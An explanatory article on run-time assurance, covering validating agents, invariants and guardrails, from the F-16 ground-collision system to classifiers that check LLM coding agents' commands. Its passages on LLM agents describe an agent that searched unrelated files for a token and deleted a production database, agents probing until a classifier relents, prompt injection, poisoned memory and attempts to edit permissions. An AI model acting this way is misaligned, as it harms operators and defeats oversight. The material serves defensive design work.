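# Run-time assurance by agents that check proposed actions against safety invariants

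## What a validating agent does at run time

Run-time assurance means checking a system's decisions while it operates, and overriding them where needed, so that safety does not depend only on the component making the decisions. A proposer, which may be a person or a program, decides what to do next. A validating agent checks each proposed action and can block or replace it. Engineers have built such pairs for aircraft, spacecraft, cars, walking machines and robot arms, and now build them for language models that operate software tools.

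### The F-16 recovery of May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times normal gravity (8 g). The F-16 went into a dive, 55 degrees nose-down at more than 600 knots in full afterburner, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). It dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The instructor, in a second jet, radioed "recover" three times. At about the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up at 5 g, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the student woke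 during the manoeuvre and then pulled up harder.

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and motion to predict the path it would fly if a recovery began immediately, and continuously compares that path with a terrain profile drawn from onboard elevation data. The prediction does not depend on whether the pilot is awake. In the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the system acts when the predicted path meets the terrain profile plus a safety buffer, so the pull-up starts close to the last moment at which it would still work.

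The case contains most of the parts that a builder or a reviewer needs names for.

| Term | Meaning | In the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The component, human or machine, that decides what to do next | The pilot |
| Proposed action | An action the proposer has chosen but that has not yet happened | The flight that the controls, as they stand, would continue |
| Validating agent | The separate agent that judges each proposed action and can stop or replace it | Auto GCAS |
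| World model | The validating agent's representation of the current state and of how actions change it | Navigation data, flight-path prediction, stored terrain map |
| Invariant | A condition that must hold at every moment of operation | The aircraft never touches the terrain |
| Goal | A state the system should reach | A course clear of the ground, with the pilot back in control |
| Fallback | The action or controller that takes over after a refusal | Roll to wings level, then a 5 g pull |

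The unconscious pilot in the first row decides nothing, but the stick and throttle still carry a command, and the check treats it like any other. The same check works for an alert pilot, an unconscious one or a piece of software, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the main virtues of the design.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere", as Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*. A 5 g pull during aerial refuelling, for example, would itself cause an accident. The designers therefore deliberately left gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS stays inactive during refuelling and landing, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the whole system off.

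A validating agent can miss an unsafe action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a safe one. Pilots cared a great deal about false alarms. One told researchers that a single needless fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and it would then miss every later danger. A 1995 study tested how late an intervention should come by having pilots fly at the ground from various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided that an automatic manoeuvre was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground.

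The record since then is good. According to Shapiro, testing that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014 on its *Auto GCAS* page. The head of the company's Israeli arm repeated those figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israeli F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, the type of accident the system is meant to prevent.

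The tally of saves comes from the seller and counts only successes. Estimating the miss rate would also require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent. According to The Aviationist, Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so it might fail to prevent a crash when the recovery requires less engine power.

### One cycle of the check

An invariant may hold now even though no action can prevent its violation later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the collision. The validating agent therefore has to keep the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which some available sequence of actions preserves every invariant. For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, with distance *d*, speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the stopping distance is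 *v*²/2*a*, so the state is recoverable exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

For example, suppose a robot is rolling at 3 metres per second towards a wall 8 metres away, and can brake or accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The validating agent observes the state: 8 metres, 3 metres per second. It updates its world model.
2. It receives the proposed action. The planner wants full acceleration for the next second.
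3. It predicts the result. After that second the robot would be 4.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second.
4. It compares the prediction with the invariant "never touch the wall". The robot would not have touched it. But stopping from 4 metres per second takes 8 metres, and only 4.5 would remain, so the predicted state is not recoverable.
5. It passes the action, stops it or replaces it. Passing is out of the question here.

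Choosing between stopping an action and replacing it takes care, because a robot can keep moving after its command is blocked. If the validating agent only withholds the command, the robot coasts. After a second it is 5 metres from the wall and needs 4.5 metres to halt, which is just enough. In the F-16, withholding the pilot's input would have left the aircraft in its dive, so the system had to replace that input with a manoeuvre.

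The validating agent might replace the robot's unsafe command with full braking, as in the Simplex design, which switches from the proposer to a simpler backup controller. Or it might change the command to the nearest safe one, here an acceleration of about 0.14 metres per second squared. Hobbs and colleagues describe the mechanism as a function that takes the current state and the desired input and returns the actual input. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as close as possible to the desired input. Some systems warn before they act. Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to pull up, takes over if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the path is clear.

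The guarantee comes from repeating the check at every step. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the validating agent allows only actions that lead to another recoverable state, a safe sequence of actions is always available, and the invariants hold for as long as the system runs, whatever actions are proposed. This assumes accurate sensors, a world model that predicts correctly, a fallback that performs as modelled, and a check that finishes before the action takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their equations "are only models" and that a large enough gap between model and machine voids the guarantee.

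### Recording, proving and enforcing

People often use "verification", "monitoring" and "assurance" loosely, and a buyer who confuses them may expect protection but get a tool that only logs events. Verification before deployment is an attempt to show that no possible run of a program, or of a model of one, breaks a given property. Monitoring means observing the actual run and reporting on it, while enforcement means changing what the system does next.

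Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a car's cruise control program. Before deployment, a proof tool explores how the program behaves under the combinations of facts it might receive, such as "safe to accelerate" or "driver brakes". To keep that search manageable, Dennis assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once. A monitor then checks at run time whether actual driving fits these assumptions. In a simulated motorway where the driver could accelerate at will, the monitor correctly detected that the assumptions had been broken and raised a warning.

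The monitor only raised a warning. The original cruise control could enforce safety by overriding a driver who tried to accelerate dangerously, but Dennis removed that ability for the experiment. Dennis lists several responses a designer could attach to a monitor's warning: logging it for later analysis, handing control to a human operator, or switching to a fail-safe mode. Logging alone would not change what the car does.

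A validating agent enforces by definition, so a useful question about any product in this field is what physically happens after it refuses an action. Such an agent may well also keep records and undergo testing before deployment. For example, Auto GCAS records data about every activation, and engineers tested it for years before it flew with ordinary squadrons.

### What makes the validator an agent

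A validating agent holds beliefs about its situation, has goals as well as prohibitions, and chooses among several responses. The interlock that keeps a lift's doors shut while the car is moving also enforces an invariant, but it is not usually considered an agent because one condition triggers one fixed response.

The difference between a validating agent and an interlock is one of degree. The F-16's Auto GCAS has an elaborate world model but only one manoeuvre, so it is fairly close to an interlock. A sister system that prevents collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues note two advantages of simpler systems: engineers can verify a few fixed responses in advance, and pilots trust a manoeuvre they recognise from their training. A wider choice is justified where no single response suits every danger. For example, a delivery robot that meets an obstacle may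 do best to wait, go round it or call someone, and freezing in a doorway could itself be hazardous.

One established way to program such choices is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program whose choices follow from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing at the moment. Plans connect them to actions. A validating agent for a small robot, adapted from an example of Dennis's, might have three plans, with the earlier ones taking priority:

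1. If you believe the proposed move leads into an obstacle, stop the robot.
2. If you believe the proposed move follows a path, pass it.
3. If you believe neither, hold position and call the operator.

Only two beliefs matter here, so a reader can check all four possible situations by hand. When a box is on the path, both beliefs are true. The robot stops with the plans in this order, but it would drive into the box if the first two were swapped. Dennis reports that mistakes of this kind, where the programmer gets the priorities wrong for several things happening at once, are typical of those found by formally checking such agents.

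The main reason to prefer a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent in the validating role is that a reviewer can see which belief and which plan led it to refuse an action. Those beliefs can still be false, because separate software turns camera images and range readings into statements such as "there is an obstacle". If that software overlooks a glass door, the agent will run into the door even though its plan is sound.

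### Where the idea came from, and why it has returned

The practice predates its name. According to Shapiro, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory devised Auto GCAS in the 1980s and had it fully working by the early 1990s, but the programme then stalled. It revived after Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data in 2003 and found that the earlier study had not calculated rates. When Mapes added flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

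The term "run-time assurance" comes from computer science. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, an Abu Dhabi institute that develops such systems, credits it to Lee, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications*. Writing about software in general, they argued that proofs establish that a design is correct but not that its implementation is, and that testing covers an implementation only in part. Their framework therefore checked a program's current execution against a formal specification as the program ran.

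Lui Sha supplied the other half, the backup that takes over. His 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" made the Simplex architecture widely known. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The design is older than the 2001 article, and Hobbs and colleagues cite *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) among its sources.

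Validating agents now also check controllers built with machine learning. A neural network that flies or drives is usually too complex to prove safe, and its developers keep retraining it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the checking mechanism takes no more work when the proposer is more complex, and need not be repeated when the proposer changes. Faster computers also help, since predicting a trajectory in every cycle has only recently become practical for complicated machines. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports flight tests of AI-capable F-16s with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in.

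Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the proposer, not a substitute for it. That seems right even if the check is perfect, because if it refuses every second action, the system will stay safe but accomplish very little.

Language-model agents fit this pattern. To delete a file or send a payment, the model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and nothing happens until ordinary software carries out the call. A validating component, usually called a guardrail, can check the call before the software runs it. The guardrail doesn't need information about how the model arrived at the request, just as Auto GCAS doesn't need information about why the control stick is in its current position.

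The world model is much harder to carry over. Auto GCAS can use the laws of flight and a map of the ground, but no comparable equations predict the consequences of sending an email. An invariant such as "never disclose a customer's private data" also can't be measured as a physical distance.

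## Deciding what to delegate and where the check sits

A designer first has to decide how much authority to give the validating agent. With a veto, the agent can stop an action, and the proposer has to come up with another. The agent may also be able to carry out a replacement action itself. Or the designer can move a whole class of decisions from the proposer to the validating agent.

### Veto, replacement or ownership

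A plain veto is the easiest to build, because the validating agent needs no ability to plan. It works where doing nothing is safe, which is often true of software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews risky commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to a person. Without this limit, the agent may eventually find a harmful command that the classifier passes.

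When a check blocks a moving machine's action, the machine usually needs a replacement action, which must also be safe. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a very simple replacement on a robot arm, in which an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes. Of 180 runs with faults, the arm left the permitted workspace in 83 without this stop and in 19 with it. The arm doesn't finish its task once the brakes lock.

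It makes sense for the checking agent to own a decision when the decision follows a clear rule and the proposer's skill adds little. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration at Collins Aerospace with a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering, while separate software chooses between normal speed, slow and halt. Going slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the position estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

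Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, divide authority further. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, a validated physics model decides, and a human can override the result. The authors work for the company that builds the system, but their main argument is sound. A learned model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so its confidence can't replace a check. Where no validated model exists, as with the consequences of an email, the decision depends on written rules, a second language model or a person.

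People often miss dangerous commands when they approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests. They had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. However, Anthropic's ordinary users reject 39 percent of the plans they review but only 3 percent of individual requests, which suggests giving people fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

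### Four places a monitor can look

Cofer lists four places to put a monitor around a learned component. The examples below apply them to the taxiing aircraft.

| What the monitor reads | A failure it can catch | A failure it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| The component's inputs | Afternoon images, when the training images all came from the morning | A familiar-looking image that the network misreads |
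| Its internal state | Unusual activity inside the network, linked to low confidence | A wrong estimate with normal activity and high confidence |
| Its outputs | A position estimate that jumps several metres between frames | A steady, plausible estimate that is two metres off |
| The state of the whole system | The aircraft drifting towards the runway edge, whatever the cause | The same drift when the position sensor is wrong |

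For the demonstration, engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images. When they ran it at four in the afternoon, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, and the system used whichever estimate had the highest confidence. The input monitor only helped decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting. This division seems sensible because an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to a dangerous action.

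If a monitor watches only the whole system, the aircraft may already be off course when the alarm comes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that combining detectors for sudden inconsistencies and for slow loss of progress allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single method. These methods do not eliminate what *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) calls a silent failure, in which a system keeps running confidently on a false picture of the world.

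The same positions exist around a coding agent. In auto mode, one program scans web pages and files for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and a classifier checks the agent's commands. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier also receives the current state of the code repository. Reading the model's written reasoning comes closest to monitoring its internal state. Anthropic treats this as a complement to checking actions, because the reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, and action checks can catch a model that hides its reasoning.

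Cofer also warns that the monitor and the backup may be no easier to verify than the network, a problem that applies to all four positions. They are clearly easier to verify when the limit is a runway edge, but probably not when the check requires a judgement such as whether the user would want an email sent.

### Conditions for a check that counts

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that controls every access to a protected resource. It has four requirements, each of which real systems have failed to meet: it must run every time, be impossible to bypass, resist changes by the program it controls, and be small enough to examine.

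**The check must always run.** In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected the need to brake hard 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to accident investigators' preliminary findings reported by Fortune (2018). Uber relied on the driver to brake instead, but the system could not alert the driver, who braked only after the impact, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Uber's reason for disabling the braking resembles the F-16 pilots' worry about needless fly-ups.

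Users of coding agents disable checks more casually. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written rules to let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The agent proposing actions must have no way around the checker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)). The same call to the cloud provider deleted the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Botcrawl relays the founder's account that the agent had run into a credential problem,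 searched files unrelated to its task, and found a working access token. A checker attached only to the agent's approved tools could easily miss such a call. It is safer to keep powerful credentials where only the checker can use them.

A check is a gate only if the proposer can't skip it, though an optional check can still help. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated an electricity grid on which language models decided whether groups of solar panels could export more power, at the risk of pushing the voltage too high. The models usually compared the grid data with independent meters on their own initiative. But a planted note that verification was unnecessary led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests. In a later experiment, Xia offered two models a complete checking tool. They used it in at least 93 percent of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations.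 For a simple script that never used the tool, the requirement prevented all 72 violations but also blocked every safe export. Enforcement therefore matters most when the proposer is careless or hostile, which a designer often can't know in advance.

**The agent proposing an action must be unable to change the check.** An agent that edits files might edit the file containing its own permissions, which auto mode's default rules forbid. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a rule checker for tool-using agents, requires protecting both the checker and the path from its verdict to the tool.

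If the validating agent is a language model, the proposer can also influence it by argument. Anthropic therefore removes the proposing agent's messages and tool results from the classifier's input. In tests, leaving both in made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's wishes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a restricted area called a sandbox. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer model can approve the request, but approval doesn't loosen the sandbox's standing limits. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a run after repeated refusals.

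**The monitor must be small enough to examine.** *Agenra* uses a small core with machine-checked proofs. *Tether* (2026) does the same for a monitor of agents that work in a terminal. One of its proofs shows that the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict. But a small monitor like *Agenra*'s core can enforce only the rules people have written.

A language-model classifier is too large to examine this way, so its builders have to measure how often it errs. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Fixing one weakness can also create another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, the classifier caught about half of the unfamiliar attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent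 of those it had previously caught.

### Independence and common-mode failure

A check can meet all these conditions and still approve wrong actions because it relies on the same false information as the proposer. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. Multiplying the two components' error rates therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often both will fail.

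In Xia's grid, an ordinary gate used a physics model to predict the voltage but took its data from the same solar equipment as the proposer. It approved 3 percent of unsafe requests when the data was unaltered and 95 percent when a simulated attacker falsified it. Querying the same equipment again hardly helped, since the attacker could falsify the second response too. Tightening the limit by a safety margin of half a percent wasn't much better, because the gate still approved 71 percent of unsafe requests and refused 51 percent of safe ones.

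Xia then gave the gate readings from four electricity meters that the attacker could not alter. At each meter the gate checked that

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ upper limit.

It also tried part of the request first to see whether the grid responded as predicted. Unsafe approvals under attack fell to 3.1 percent. The gate refused 22 percent of safe requests, although Xia had deliberately placed every request close to the limit.

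Independent evidence has to be able to override the shared evidence. When Xia merged the gate's new readings into the existing estimate of the grid's state, the false data largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to produce equal false alarms, the merged estimate let through 32 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 percent for the direct check.

The predicted rise was still a weak point, because it depended partly on what the solar equipment reported. An attack using those reports got 87 percent of unsafe requests past the improved gate. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the operator's own settings instead. Attacks tailored to the gate then succeeded 20 percent of the time. Accidental errors in the wiring records were also hard to catch, because they corrupted both the grid model and the interpretation of meter readings.

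Other systems can share faults in less obvious places:

- **Sensors.** Cameras, radar and laser scanners can all look healthy while a calibration error shifts their data, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. In Cofer's aircraft, the inertial monitor starts from a position supplied by satellite navigation or image processing, so it would inherit any error in that position.
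- **Latent states.** Many learned systems compress what their sensors report into a compact internal summary, called a latent state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the example of a robot whose summary loses track of a hidden obstacle, so that its planner chooses a path that only looks clear. A validating agent reading the same summary would approve that path.
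- **Clocks.** A position calculated just now may come from an old camera image. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging age by when the sensor took the measurement, using a common clock. If that clock stalls, though, old data will look fresh to both components, so the validating agent needs a second timer to compare it with.
- **Models.** Anthropic's classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The agent may well have made the same mistake. This could be a shared blind spot, but an ambiguous request might mislead an unrelated model too.

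Using different technology doesn't guarantee independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that detectors based on different physical principles may still share a power supply, actuator or configuration procedure. *SafeDSE* (2026) distinguishes random hardware faults, which a separate processor can contain, from design mistakes, which call for a different design. A reviewer should therefore trace every input to the verdict back to its source, including the inputs to the world model, and trace the path from a refusal to the part that physically stops the action.

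*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer can use outputs from the learned system without losing its guarantee, as long as those outputs come from functions independent of the one it is checking. For example, a monitor for missed obstacles could use the learned lane detector, but shouldn't use the learned obstacle detector to decide whether an obstacle is there.

### Manipulated inputs and poisoned memory

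Engineers can measure the rate of random sensor errors, but an attacker chooses when and where errors occur. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out when a monitor can still guarantee safety. Suppose measurements have no noise and an attacker controls up to *q* measurement channels, but nobody knows which. The monitor can then keep the system safe without intervening unnecessarily if and only if the facts that matter for safety can still be determined after any 2*q* channels are removed.

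Suppose a robot has two distance sensors, and an attacker may have falsified the reading from either one. If one reports 8 metres and the other reports 2, no software can tell which is right. A third, accurate sensor would resolve the disagreement. With only two, the validating agent can assume the shorter distance is correct and stop the robot, which is safe but lets the attacker halt it at will.

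The result favours a few well-protected sensors over many exposed ones. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile network, three counters that phones could not influence raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Encryption and digital signatures are not enough, because a phone can truthfully report poor conditions that its owner created on purpose, and the report will pass every authenticity check. A monitor that reads only the agents' own messages cannot tolerate even one corrupt channel.

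Language-model agents face a similar problem with text. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, warn that poisoned memory is more persistent because a false entry can influence every later session that retrieves it. If the memory wrongly records that the user approved a deletion, a validating agent that consults it will make the same mistake as the agent that proposed the deletion.

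Defenders can keep approvals in a store that the proposer cannot write to, and record where each remembered item came from. They should also recheck tool descriptions, since a supplier can change one after the user trusts it. Lotfi and colleagues see no robust way yet to verify that an agent's long-term memory is authentic, so permission to do something harmful shouldn't depend on that memory.

Hiding tool results from the classifier, as Anthropic does, keeps planted text away from it, but the classifier then can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or invented it. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, three recent Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded. Even with the permission checks off, only 0.09 percent succeeded, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models themselves.

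### Before the actuators or before the tool call

On a robot, the check belongs between the planner and the actuators, the motors and brakes that control movement. Every command that can move the robot has to pass through it, including commands from manual controls and test commands sent by software updates. The check has to continue throughout the movement, because a person may step into the path after the command has been approved.

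In simulations by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026, *Harnessing Embodied Agents*), several methods were equally good at blocking unauthorised actions before they began, but those that checked only beforehand detected none of the violations that developed during execution. Continuous monitoring detected 61.3 percent of them and cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 percent. Qin and colleagues also note that a blocked software message leaves no physical trace, whereas a robot whose action is blocked still has a position, a speed and perhaps an object in its grip.

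The natural place to check a tool-using agent's actions is just before the tool call, but a call such as "run this script" may reveal little about what the script does. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at this level cover only the actions an agent declares, and puts its own monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and can block a harmful one while the rest of the tool continues. Lower-level events are harder to interpret. Opening a file and then a network connection might be a routine backup or data theft, so a check at that level still needs information about the task.

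Software actions can also be delayed for checking, which is rarely possible with a moving robot. *Kairos* can hold an outgoing effect, such as a message, in a staging area and release it once the check is complete. If it later refuses the effect, it has to notify the agent, or the agent will carry on as though the message had gone out.

Some agents will need both gates. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations in which general-purpose models issued low-level robot commands directly. The same agent can now work in software and on a robot. A gate in front of the motors would not stop such an agent from editing the map the gate uses to decide where the robot may go.

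## Writing down the invariants and goals

A safety check can enforce only the conditions that someone has written down. People usually start from a sentence like "the robot must not hit anything", but a program can't evaluate it until someone decides what to measure, when to measure it, and which value separates safe from unsafe.

### From a hazard to a formula

Consider a small robot driving towards a wall. Getting from the danger to a condition that software can check takes four steps.

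1. A hazard analysis lists the harmful outcomes and their possible causes. Here the robot hits the wall, perhaps because it was going too fast to stop, because it reacted late, or because its distance sensor was wrong.
2. A plain requirement states what must not happen: "The robot shall not hit the wall."
3. A structured sentence has fixed slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response: "While moving, the robot shall always keep at least its stopping distance from the wall." NASA's requirements tool FRET, for example, translates sentences of this kind into formulas.
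4. A formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, makes the sentence exact: □(moving → *d* ≥ stopping distance). The box means "always", the arrow means "implies", and *d* is the distance to the wall.

The formula covers speed and reaction time but not the faulty sensor, which needs a separate remedy, such as an independent sensor.

Most of the difficulty is in turning the plain requirement into a structured sentence. Translated directly, "shall not hit the wall" becomes □(*d* > 0), where *d* is the distance to the wall. The formula is correct but useless as a trigger, because the robot is already touching the wall when the condition fails.

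Suppose the robot moves at speed *v*, brakes at *b* = 2 m/s², and reacts after *t* = 0.2 seconds. It covers *v·t* before the brakes act and another *v*²/(2*b*) while braking, so the condition it needs is

*d* ≥ *v·t* + *v*²/(2*b*).

The simpler condition for a recoverable state, *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, is the same thing with no reaction time.

| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Distance needed |
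|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.16 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.40 m |

A programmer might instead choose a fixed trigger, say 5 cm. Under the same assumptions, this prevents contact only at speeds up to 0.2 m/s. At 1 m/s, the robot covers the 5 cm in a twentieth of a second and hits the wall at full speed before the brakes engage. A fixed trigger of 1.4 metres would be safe up to 2 m/s, but it would also stop a slow robot far from any wall, so the robot could never dock.

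The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the reaction time. If the planner is accelerating at 1 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, a robot that starts at 1 m/s needs 0.58 metres to stop instead of 0.45. If the speed is constant but a wet floor halves the braking, it needs 0.70 metres. The reaction time also has to include the wait for the next check, because the robot may cross the limit just after a check.

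In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno define a safety margin for a drone that must stay inside a virtual fence. The margin is the distance the drone can fly in one checking period plus the distance it can drift against a corrective command. They call recoverable states "enforceable", so the invariant to write down is "stay in the enforceable states", which is a smaller region than the one inside the fence.

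### Always and eventually

Temporal logic also has an operator for "eventually", written ◇. A delivery robot's goal might be ◇(at the dock). A monitor can do much less with "eventually" than with "always".

"Never touch the wall" is a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the dock" is a liveness property because every finite run can be continued into one that satisfies it. A robot that has wandered around a warehouse for a week hasn't violated this second requirement, since it may still arrive tomorrow. A monitor that observes only what has happened so far can therefore never detect a violation of it.

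Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that every monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. His argument rests on three constraints. The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. The monitor can't observe future steps, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable now even if later steps would have made it acceptable. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

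Schneider's main example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A two-state monitor can enforce this policy. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send. In another example, a monitor can prevent a shop from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the shop may stop.

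Giving a goal a deadline lets a monitor detect when the goal has been missed, such as when a robot fails to reach the dock within 60 seconds. The monitor may still be unable to prevent this. Schneider points out that a monitor can halt a program but not the passage of time, so it can't enforce a limit in seconds on how long someone waits for a resource, though it can enforce a limit counted in program steps. A robot's momentum can also keep it moving after its program halts. It helps to separate the events in a specification that the validating agent can block from those it can only observe, and to write the invariants so that the agent acts while there is still an event it can block.

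A monitor that can hold back a program's actions and insert others can enforce more requirements than one that can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study such monitors, which they call edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. For example, if every session that does anything must eventually write an audit entry, the monitor can hold back each action while the program continues as if it had happened, then release the whole batch once the program writes the entry. This works for requirements where every valid endless run repeatedly reaches points where the actions so far satisfy the requirement. It fails for "every opened file must eventually be closed" when there are several files, because a valid program might always have at least one open, and the monitor could then never release the batch.

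Some actions also can't be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. A monitor can't pretend to have sent the email, and nothing can recall it once it is sent. When the program doesn't need an immediate reply, it is practical for the monitor to hold the action back, as the *Kairos* monitor does in its staging area.

If the program never writes its audit entry, the monitor holds back all its actions forever. This enforces the policy, because no unaudited action takes effect, but the program accomplishes nothing.

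### Goals beside invariants

An agent can satisfy a specification made only of invariants by doing nothing, so the specification gives no reason to prefer a working robot to an idle one. This follows from Schneider's result. Forbidding further runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor can always be stricter than the policy requires, even to the point of blocking every action.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with language-model agents that carried out customer transactions. Even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, and the reviewers rate the certainty of most such findings as very low. Still, the share of tasks completed correctly without a violation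 is the right measure to ask a vendor for, since a count of blocked actions would have made this system look excellent.

Writing down the goal also lets the validating agent choose between actions that satisfy the invariants. If braking and steering around a box would both satisfy them, the goal is the agent's only basis for choosing to steer.

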